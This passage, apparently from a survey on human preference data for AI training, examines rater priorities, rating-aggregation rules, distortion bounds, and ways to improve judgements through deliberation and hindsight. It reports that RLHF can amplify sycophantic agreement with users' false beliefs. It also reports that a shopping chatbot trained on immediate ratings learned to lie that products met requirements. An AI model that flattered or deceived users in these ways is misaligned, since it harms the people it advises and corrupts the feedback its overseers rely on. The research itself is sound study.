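In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM data to test whether people's ratings match their stated priorities. Before talking to any AI, 1,396 people said how important seven qualities, such as creativity and safety, were to them in an AI's answers. They then scored 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. The researchers first looked for signs of each quality in the text, for example by counting cautious phrases as a sign of safety. People who gave a quality a higher priority did not reward these signs detectably more (a difference of 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25).

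But most of these signs were poor measures. Cautious phrases, for instance, had almost no relation to whether people thought an answer was safe. So Chen and colleagues also used *other* participants' opinions of how creative or safe each model's answers were. By this measure, people who prioritized a quality one standard deviation more gave 0.93 more points for a typical difference in it. The link vanished when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, so it was specific to the right one. It was also small compared with the link between ratings and length, which the survey never asked about. A typical difference in length went with a difference of 5.6 points.

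People's stated priorities also didn't help predict which answers they would rank higher. A model with no information about the individual ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and none of four ways of adding the priorities detectably improved on that. Comments about particular answers were slightly more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and adding such comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from improving the general model.

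One reason may be that people mostly agree about what matters in the abstract. On average, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and of factual, informative answers at 89, so the researchers had little disagreement about either to work with. People's disagreements about actual answers may come more from differences in what they count as helpful. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* had already reported that the priorities people stated in a survey were only weakly correlated with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

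A person's broader moral values might predict more about their ratings than these priorities, which concern AI answers. In the study of offensive comments, Davani and colleagues gave raters a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, then sorted them into six groups based on similar answers. If these values drove the ratings, people should agree more within their group than with outsiders. Only one group clearly did, with agreement of 0.18 among its members and 0.12 with everyone else. Members of another group agreed less with each other than with outsiders. Region predicted agreement more consistently, perhaps because people in the same region share a sense of which words are insulting.

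Li and colleagues found that raters' traits, such as their education and experience of toxic content, helped to explain disagreement about harm, especially when combined with the prompt's topic. Predictions also improved when a model accounted for the individual rater. But education and experience are not values, and demographics may be a poor substitute for measuring values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between raters' demographics and their moral values, but it had only 57 raters and could easily have missed one.

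People's values may also affect what they think a text says, before they judge whether it is good. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 people which of 19 values various social media posts expressed. Although the participants had been trained and had passed a short test, the average rank correlation between two people's answers was only 0.20. This somewhat understates their agreement, because a small difference can change the ranking a lot when a post expresses few values. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. If the same happens with AI answers, a rater who values achievement may see ambition in a business plan where another sees recklessness. Defining "helpful" more precisely would not fully remove that difference.

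Even when researchers know someone's values, they may not know which answer those values favour. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for work. Three AI advisers replied to each, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision:

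| Adviser's decision | Adviser's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the person's values | Based on the person's values | 40% |
| Favoured by the person's values | Based on the person's values | 31% |
| Favoured by the person's values | Based on the competing value | 29% |

The most popular adviser would tell someone who valued friendship above achievement to stay at home, arguing that looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself. Perhaps people wanted to hear a case they hadn't considered. But the researchers, not the participants, decided that friendship favoured the party. Some participants may have cared deeply about their friends and thought that missing one party would do no harm.

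## How many judgements are combined into one score

When six of ten raters pick the flattering answer and four pick the blunt one, the developer still needs a single label or score to train on. Developers can use several rules to combine the ratings, and different rules can lead to different winners from the same ratings.

### Which errors cancel out

A developer can average the ratings. The mean of ten ratings has about a third as much random error as a single rating, but it keeps any bias that the raters share.

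The same is true of majority voting. If one of two answers really is better and raters judge independently, the majority does this well:

| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |

In the second row, something such as flattery sways most raters towards the worse answer, so adding raters makes the verdict less accurate. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons has the same strength and weakness.

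These rules treat all raters as equally good. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. The method starts with provisional verdicts, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each rater matches them. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. A rater who is right 90% of the time can outvote two who are each right 60% of the time, because when they disagree with the first rater, that rater has an 80% chance of being correct.

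*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting on simulated votes, where every item had a true label and raters erred independently. Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven percentage points more accurate, but the difference was only a little over three points when none of the simulated raters was adversarial.

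A preference may have no true label, though. If 80% of raters prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer brief ones, the method will estimate that the second group is inaccurate. If that group chooses the shorter answer consistently enough, the method will even count their votes as evidence for the longer one, as it would for a rater who had mixed up the buttons.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They assume that each pair has a true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary and not necessarily the one correct answer. Their version also gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. In MultiPref, this version raised the share of pairs labelled as ties from 12% to 29%, and they left the ties out of training. The resulting models did better on 32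 of the 36 benchmark results in their main comparison.

Some of that gain may have little to do with knowing which raters are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgements as if it were one person. The method still helped, perhaps partly by removing disputed pairs. The benchmarks also rely on AI judges with a single standard, so they can't show whether the models became worse for people with minority tastes.

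Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, which makes errors harder to find. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every label that agrees with the model and adjusts only labels that contradict it. When 10 to 30% of labels were reversed at random, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of a model trained in the ordinary way on clean labels. But real labels that contradict the model could come from careless raters or from people who want something unusual, and a single judgement isn't enough to tell which.

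Developers can avoid penalising dissent by weighting raters by how consistently they repeat their own judgements, one option Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. A rater who always prefers brevity would then keep full weight, but so would one who is always swayed by compliments.

### When a minority cares more

Suppose the six raters who chose the flattering answer would score it one point above the blunt one, while the other four would score the blunt one five points higher. The flattering answer wins the vote 6–4. But the blunt answer gets 20 more points from the four raters and only 6 fewer from the six, so its mean score is 1.4 points higher.

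The mean is the better guide to total benefit only if one point represents the same amount of benefit for everyone. Raters use scales differently, and a rater who knows that scores will be averaged can exaggerate. Using the mean also raises the moral question of whether large benefits to a few should outweigh small benefits to many.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a case where the strong preferences of a few people plausibly should outweigh the weak preferences of many. A company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most of the customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a moment but may leave a few not knowing how to afford college. Siththaranjan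 and colleagues add that the opposite policy of catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

If raters always choose the answer they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Some randomness in their choices can reveal part of this. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, people with a one-point preference choose the answer they prefer 73% of the time, and people with a five-point preference do so 99% of the time. The blunt answer would then win 56% of the choices if 40% of raters preferred it by five points and the rest preferred the other answer by one point. However, the choices would barely distinguish a ten-point preference from a five-point one.

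How strongly people prefer an answer matters across requests as well as across people. Two users might agree about which answer is better for every prompt, while one cares mostly about medical questions and the other mostly about jokes. If a developer must choose between a model that is better at medicine and one that is better at jokes, these users need different models, even though they chose the same answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that for this reason no method can always find the best model from choices alone, and argues for also recording how much people value an improvement.

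### How a third answer can change the winner

Now add a third answer, C, which gives the same blunt warning as B but is slightly harder to read. Of the raters, 60% rank the flattering answer first (A, B, C), and 40% rank it last (B, C, A). If every rater compares every pair, the average number of wins per rater is:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flattering) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
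| B (blunt) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (blunt, less clear) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other options, but B has the most wins overall because everyone prefers it to C. Ranking options by their average wins is called the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. In this example, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.54 for B and 0 for C. These scores give B a 58% chance of being chosen over A, but 60% of raters choose A.

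When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data as well as it can, it predicts the number of wins each answer really had, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. The result is the same whether the conflicting judgements come from people with different values, one person in different moods, or two sets of instructions.

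B may still be the right winner. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics of the rule say it rewards blandness.

It is harder to defend a result that depends on whether C is included. C is little more than a worse copy of B, and adding it provides no new information about whether people prefer A or B. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling from a model, which may produce one version of an idea or twenty. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It works if the developer has a good measure of how similar two answers are.

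Some developers first reduce the judgements on each pair to the majority's verdict. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A is first again. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences is a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

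Sometimes no answer beats all the others head-to-head. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If each answer gets a single score, the scores can't match all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, if preferences have no particular structure. Real raters mostly agree that gibberish is bad, so cycles are probably less common in practice than the proof suggests.

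A reward model can also misjudge a pair of answers when everyone agrees which is better. It has to score every answer with the same internal settings, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the settings that best fit all the comparisons together can reverse a unanimous preference between two answers. The proof covers a simplified reward model that adds up fixed features of the text, though later work extends it to some richer models.

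### How much benefit can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how badly these problems can hurt users on average. In their model, each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. Users choose between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between the answers' benefits multiplied by β. As in the Boltzmann model, a larger β means more reliable choices. The paper defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the trained model provides, so 1 is perfect and 2 means that users get half the achievable average benefit.

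They proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This holds even with unlimited users, provided there are many possible answers. They also found an upper limit for the Borda count, which is the square of the same expression:

| β | Chance of choosing a benefit of 1 over 0 | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for the Borda count |
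|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Putting numbers into their proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose β is 5. A fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group chooses A 99% of the time, while the second group, which has only a slight preference against A, rejects it 62% of the time. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A's average benefit is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08, but the comparison data don't distinguish A from the rest. If many answers are available, a developer will probably choose one of the others and deliver about 40% of the possible benefit.

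In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Under such a limit, the worst case for RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer's choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other. The exponential result assumes that raters compare a mix of answers very different from what the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case can get when the mix matches what the starting model tends to write.

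These are worst cases, so they show what a method can't rule out rather than what usually happens. Still, Gölz and colleagues think they matter for public leaderboards. Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to pooled votes, so its top model may not be the one that benefits users most on average. Gölz and colleagues are also concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking depends on which pairs people see.

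In principle, asking each person for more than one comparison could show whether a population is indifferent or split between strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The developer must also record which judgements came from the same rater, and many public datasets don't include this information.

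### Alternatives to a single pooled score

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but they didn't include labels showing which standard applied to each pair. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of them. A model that predicted ranges did worse when they used its average score (32%), but better when they judged each answer by the very bottom of its range (13%). Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

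Predicting disagreement didn't help until the developer decided what to do about it. Avoiding any answer that some raters would strongly object to is sensible for dangerous requests, but applying the same policy to tone would remove everything that anyone dislikes.

Developers can also train for different groups of users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a method that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. From each person in the training data, the method saw only one choice, simulated from the ratings, and the researchers then used other people's ratings to measure how much benefit each group received. They repeated the test with ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which came from the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 playing sixteen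 personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group:

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to users' groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, everyone pooled | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, everyone pooled | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No learning, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning trains a model so that, on average, no other model's answers would beat its own in a vote. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole. For the worst-served group of coffee drinkers, though, both pooled methods were worse than handing out coffees at random, because they shifted everyone's coffee towards the majority's taste.

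The method works best when members of a group share a favourite, in which case its distortion can approach 1. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at some of the data, and an AI playing personas may exaggerate how much people differ. Finding useful groups for real AI answers could be harder, since people's stated priorities and moral values have so far predicted their ratings only weakly. These figures also don't measure the drawbacks of tailoring answers to groups. People who like flattery would get more of it, and Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce the views people already hold.

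A third approach is to choose a voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds training objectives that each reproduce a particular rule, and finds in experiments that they behave differently when raters disagree. Nash learning amounts to a rule called maximal lotteries. In the example with the unclear copy, it would always give answer A, which wins every head-to-head contest. With the three groups whose preferences form a cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. This treats the groups evenly, but a user who asks the same question twice may get opposite advice.

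No voting rule can recover how strongly raters prefer an answer if the interface didn't collect that information. If six of the ten raters mildly prefer the flattering answer and always choose it, all of these rules will pick it, however strongly the other four prefer a different one.

### What happens when a developer selects for high scores

Developers use these scores to train a model to produce high-scoring answers, or to choose the highest-scoring answer from many. Both uses change how much errors in the scores matter.

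Suppose that real quality accounts for 60% of the variance in scores, and the other 40% is error unrelated to quality, with both roughly bell-shaped. Then

expected quality above average = 0.6 × score above average

An answer that scores 2 units above average is expected to be only 1.2 units better. The other 0.8 is error, because choosing answers with high scores favours those that raters happened to overrate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts accurately on the observed data, but the option it rates highest lies where data is sparse. The actual gain from choosing that option is zero, despite the predicted gain.

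If the 0.8 comes from luck, such as raters misreading a sentence, it does little damage, because the chosen answer is still better than average and luck has no pattern for a model to learn. If it comes from flattery, the chosen answer contains 0.8 units more flattery than usual, and training will teach the model to flatter. If each unit of flattery did more than 1.5 units of harm that raters hadn't noticed, the chosen answer would be worse than an average one.

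*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly separates true quality from a feature that raters reward for no good reason. In one of its examples, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward model had looked accurate during training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens with agreement. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(strength × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers all score half a point more than answers that correct the user, training raises agreement to 41% at a strength of 1 and to 76% at a strength of 4, even though the raters' bias is the same in both cases.

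Shapira and colleagues show that when training is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average score. When training is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to raise it. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with changes little, since there is hardly any agreement to amplify. In their experiments, higher scores for agreeing answers were common and changed behaviour in every setup. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop agreement from rising. This is a good solution for a bias that developers already know about and can detect in text.

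More data helps with random error, but slowly. Leo Gao and colleagues found that as training moves a model further from its starting point, real quality first rises and then stalls or falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by about 22%. They recommend letting the model move further from its starting point only as log M grows.

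The judge was a large reward model used in place of people, with one consistent set of preferences. The slow growth therefore comes from limited data, not from conflict between raters or any bias they share.

### When simple pooling is good enough

Many developers would say that all this exaggerates the importance of close cases. If 90% of raters in every group prefer the answer with the correct rent figure, then the mean, the majority, Dawid and Skene's method and the Bradley–Terry formula will all rank it first. The answers about the sky support this view. Two of the six were factually wrong and few personas liked them best, so even the pooled methods did much better for the worst-served group than picking at random.

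Pooled scores can rank answers by average benefit even when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens if people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. An answer about the Pell Grant violates the requirement of a shared distribution, because opinions of it vary far more than opinions of the alternatives.

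Large samples make small differences look more certain than they should. With 10,000 independent comparisons, a developer can be confident that an answer that won 52% of them is more popular than its rival. But the Compar:IA results suggest that such a small lead could come entirely from bold text.

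## Whether more thought, discussion or hindsight improves a judgement

No way of combining ratings can remove a bias that most raters share, so developers can also try to improve each judgement before they pool it. They can have raters score the parts of an answer separately, discuss the answer with other raters, reflect on it with an AI's help, or wait to judge it until they know how its advice turned out. A considered judgement is one given after this kind of information, time, reflection or discussion.

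If a person's values are what she would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, her considered judgements should reflect those values better than her quick judgements do. But more thought, discussion and hindsight each also give other people a chance to influence her, so a changed rating is not necessarily a better one.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

Raters can slow down by judging several qualities one at a time. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, tested this on 200 pairs of texts, split at random into two groups. For one group, three raters said which text was better. For the other, they first scored each text on five qualities, such as readability, logic and how well it met the request, before giving an overall verdict. Scoring the qualities first raised agreement on the overall verdict by about 5 percentage points and slowed raters down by only about 10%. Raters at the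 time usually agreed on 60 to 75% of comparisons.

The gain could be due to chance. If each group had 100 pairs and raters agreed about 70% of the time, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 5 points. Even if the gain is real, raters may agree more because they have just scored the same five qualities and are all thinking about them, whether or not those qualities are the ones that matter.

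Newer evidence suggests that splitting a judgement into parts can make it much worse, at least when the parts replace the overall verdict. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers prompted one model to write three versions of deliberately different quality. The lawyers scored some versions on a detailed rubric, with the points for each criterion added up, and compared others as whole pieces of work.

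| Measure | Rubric scores | Whole comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 54% | 67% |
| Average correlation with the intended order, per task | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Guessing would match the intended order 50% of the time, so a single rubric judgement was barely informative. The difference in the second row is larger because that row pools many judgements. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 for each pair of versions if they were spread evenly. If the judgements were independent, a majority of 17 would be right 93% of the time when each judgement had a 67% chance of being right, but only 64% of the time when each had a 54% chance. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric judgements.

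Yang and colleagues set the quality differences between the drafts in advance so that neither method defined quality, which would have made the test circular. But the "right" order is therefore the one their prompts were meant to produce. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, but the weaker drafts might have contained most of the legal points that earned credit under the rubrics. Comparing whole drafts could then have recovered the intended order partly because of polish, which raters tend to favour anyway.

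Quan's raters used their scores on individual criteria to prepare for an overall judgement, whereas the lawyers' rubric scores were treated as the final judgement. A developer who wants raters to notice more can ask them to score each criterion first and then make an overall choice, so that anything missing from the list can still affect the result.

### Raters who talk to each other

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used discussion to settle disagreements about long research reports written by AI. Three raters with PhD-level training ranked the reports independently, using rubrics. When their rankings differed, they discussed the case and tried to agree on a ranking. The researchers discarded cases where the raters couldn't agree. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%.

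If these percentages are the share of cases on which all three agreed, discussion settled about 22 of every 37 disputes. The researchers threw out the other 15, so the finished dataset shows more agreement than there was among the raters. They also removed cases where people's assessments completely contradicted the AI scores used to produce the original ranking. They did not test whether the agreed rankings were more accurate than the first ones.

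Discussion can help when one rater has seen something the others missed. In one pair of reports in the dataset, about neural networks that keep learning, one report cited a 60.82% power reduction and a paper in *Nature Communications* but listed no references. A rater who points this out gives the others a checkable reason to change their minds.

But raters might also reach agreement because whoever is outvoted gives in. Suppose three raters judge independently which of two reports is better, and then the odd one out always joins the other two:

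| Chance that each rater is right | All three agree at first | Average accuracy at first | Accuracy after the odd one out gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 70% | 78% |
| 40% | 28% | 40% | 35% |

Agreement reaches 100% in both rows, though nobody has learned anything. Adopting the majority's view makes the average rater more accurate in the first row but less accurate in the second, where something misleads most raters.

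Researchers can detect insight more reliably by collecting private ratings before and after a discussion, and comparing the group's conclusion with the average of its members' first ratings. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) did this with language models instead of people. Groups of three models rated papers, discussed them, agreed on a rating and then rated them again privately. The groups' conclusions were closer to a human expert verdict than the averages of their first ratings were, so discussion helped more than averaging alone. The effect was small (a quarter of a standard deviation). The private second ratings were also more accurate than the first. People may behave differently because they have reputations to protect and may dislike arguing.

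Groups can lose distinctions that their members make alone. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes raters who labelled sentences about autism. Working alone, half of them marked certain sentences as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) but not specifically anti-autistic. When they worked together, they labelled the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also felt less confident about saying in front of others that a sentence was not ableist, and chose "unrelated" instead. The raters may have persuaded each other, but avoiding a label only in company suggests that they were partly concerned with how they looked.

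A developer can keep the benefits of discussion without forcing agreement by asking raters to explain what they noticed, then letting each give a final rating in private. This matters most when raters have different values. The three psychiatrists described earlier could have learned by talking that they were scoring different things, but settling on one shared score would have hidden a real disagreement.

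### Guided reflection

A rater can also reflect alone, with prompts to help her work out what she thinks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a chatbot to give such prompts. In their first study, 21 people watched a simple game in which four characters each own an orchard, and judged whether the blue character behaved respectfully as it gathered apples. Each person commented on a few varied examples. The chatbot then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider. They replied and could revise their earlier comments. Finally, the chatbot asked about an example it was unsure of. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

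A language model then used the whole conversation to predict how the person would label new examples. Blair and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a version that had the person's comments but not the reflective exchange. They did the same in a second study with nine people, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger.

| Study | Predictions with reflection | Predictions without reflection | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
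|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour, 21 people | 68% | 59% | 5 to 13 points |
| Self-driving cars, 9 people | 65% | 53% | 4 to 27 points |

These gains show that the conversation helped the model predict people's labels, but not that it improved the labels, because everyone gave them after the conversation. Someone's reasons for ignoring or caring about a feature give a model more information to predict from, even if the person's views never changed. And if the chatbot talked someone into caring about a feature, the conversation would also help a model predict the resulting labels.

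Some people's views clearly changed. Participants often began by defining respect as staying in one's own orchard, and later considered other things, such as whether the character cleared up rubbish before picking apples. Several said the chatbot's suggestions had prompted this, while others kept their original definition. The chatbot does not seem to have pushed everyone towards one view, since participants ended up with very different definitions and only one pair relied on exactly the same features.

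Reflection didn't always give the most accurate predictions of what people wanted. For the car dilemmas, a small network trained on 30 of a person's own labels predicted the rest with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the reflective conversation. But the conversation used far fewer examples, which helps when labels are expensive or people disagree widely.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 paid raters to reflect on themselves instead of on the options. The raters first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated how fair two adverts were, one for a secretary's job and one for a beauty product. Afterwards, they highlighted passages that had influenced them and explained which parts of their background had shaped their reaction. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five raters later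 gave hour-long interviews.

One woman first called the job advert "very fair", but on reflection noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. This looks like an improvement by her own standards, because she still cared about fairness and had only missed a detail in the text. But when she criticised the beauty advert for excluding people on low incomes, she attributed her reaction to her gender. Some other raters found it painful to revisit memories of discrimination, and others wrote a single word and moved on.

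The study had no control group, so it is unclear how many raters would have noticed the language requirement just by reading the advert twice. The instructions were also worded as if a rater's identity had shaped her judgement. People readily give plausible reasons for choices they made for other reasons, so some raters may have linked their judgement to their background because they were asked to.

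In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), Ye, Huang and colleagues tested a more elaborate aid. For an open-ended request, their system generates a tree of decisions that an answer depends on, such as how to interpret the question, and shows where each choice leads. In the part of the study about AI behaviour, five computer science students each picked a controversial request. They spent about ten minutes ranking four answers and then described the ideal answer and what an assistant must get right. Next they explored the tree for about 35 minutes, marking paths as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised their descriptions.

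Two of the five changed their ideal answer. One had wanted a reply about the popularity of skin-whitening products in Asia to start with the harm the products do. That person came to prefer a reply that explained the history and the market first and asked what the user wanted to explore. The other three kept their ideal answer and added considerations or an offer of help.

One of these three at first refused to polish an essay that praised European colonisation, then considered allowing it for a class exercise, but went back to refusing after realising that people could use that excuse to get around the refusal. A developer who counted only changed verdicts would record no effect, though the student now had a better reason for refusing.

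Confidence rose for three of the students and fell for two, one of whom said, "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." Losing confidence could be progress if the first view was overconfident. These are examples of what can happen, but five people are too few to estimate how often it does. Everyone also used the tree after the ranking and for more than three times as long, so another 35 minutes with a blank page might have changed their views too.

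### Rating after the outcome

Thinking harder won't tell the baker whether rents in her street will rise. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

Their main test is a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot can see the features of three products and the shopper can't. Suppose the shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy, and rates the service on the spot. Hindsight simulation adds a step between the decision and the rating:

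1. The shopper talks to the chatbot and chooses a product, or chooses nothing.
2. A separate simulation works out what happens next, such as the television arriving without 8K.
3. The shopper sees this outcome and only then rates the service.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these later ratings.

Liang and colleagues score the shopper's outcome with a measure they call true utility. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. If the purchase meets it, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so the best possible score is 1.

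Now suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K:

| What the chatbot tells the shopper | What the shopper does | Value the shopper expects | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of them has 8K (false) | Buys it | Up to 1 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying, so training on immediate ratings rewards lying. A hindsight rating depends on what the simulation shows, and the chatbot's claims are not an input to the simulation. The chatbot can still affect the outcome by influencing what the shopper buys, but making a bad purchase sound good doesn't raise the rating.

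The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. If it wrongly shows a suitable television 20% of the time, the lie still scores −0.6 on average (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 1), which is worse than the 0 for honesty. When Liang and colleagues replaced their large simulator with the small model they were training, average true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

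The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues assume that benefits count for less the later they arrive, by a factor γ at each step. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, comparing two chatbots by their simulated benefits misses the true difference by at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest benefit per step − smallest benefit per step) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the total benefit can't exceed 10. Ending the simulation after 20 steps could make the total wrong by about 1.1, compared with 0.13 after 40 steps. A simulation that ended when the baker signed her lease would leave out most of what matters to her.

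A language model, rather than people, played the shoppers, made their decisions and chose between pairs of services, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. For one small model, Llama-2-7B, training on immediate judgements brought the simulated shoppers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on judgements made with hindsight resulted in satisfaction of 0.41 and true utility of 0.18.

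Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two finished chatbots, one trained each way. Participants rated the service after making their decision, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the item they bought met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
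|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so a developer could not have told from ordinary ratings which one served them better. Their immediate ratings tracked true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the other one. Immediate ratings may therefore be informative when a chatbot tells the truth, and fail mainly when it has learned to mislead.

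Unsurprisingly, people lower their rating after learning that a product doesn't meet their needs. True utility is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion after the fact. However, the researchers gave each participant a requirement that settled what a good outcome was, so nobody had to decide whether an encouraging tone was worth a slightly worse television.

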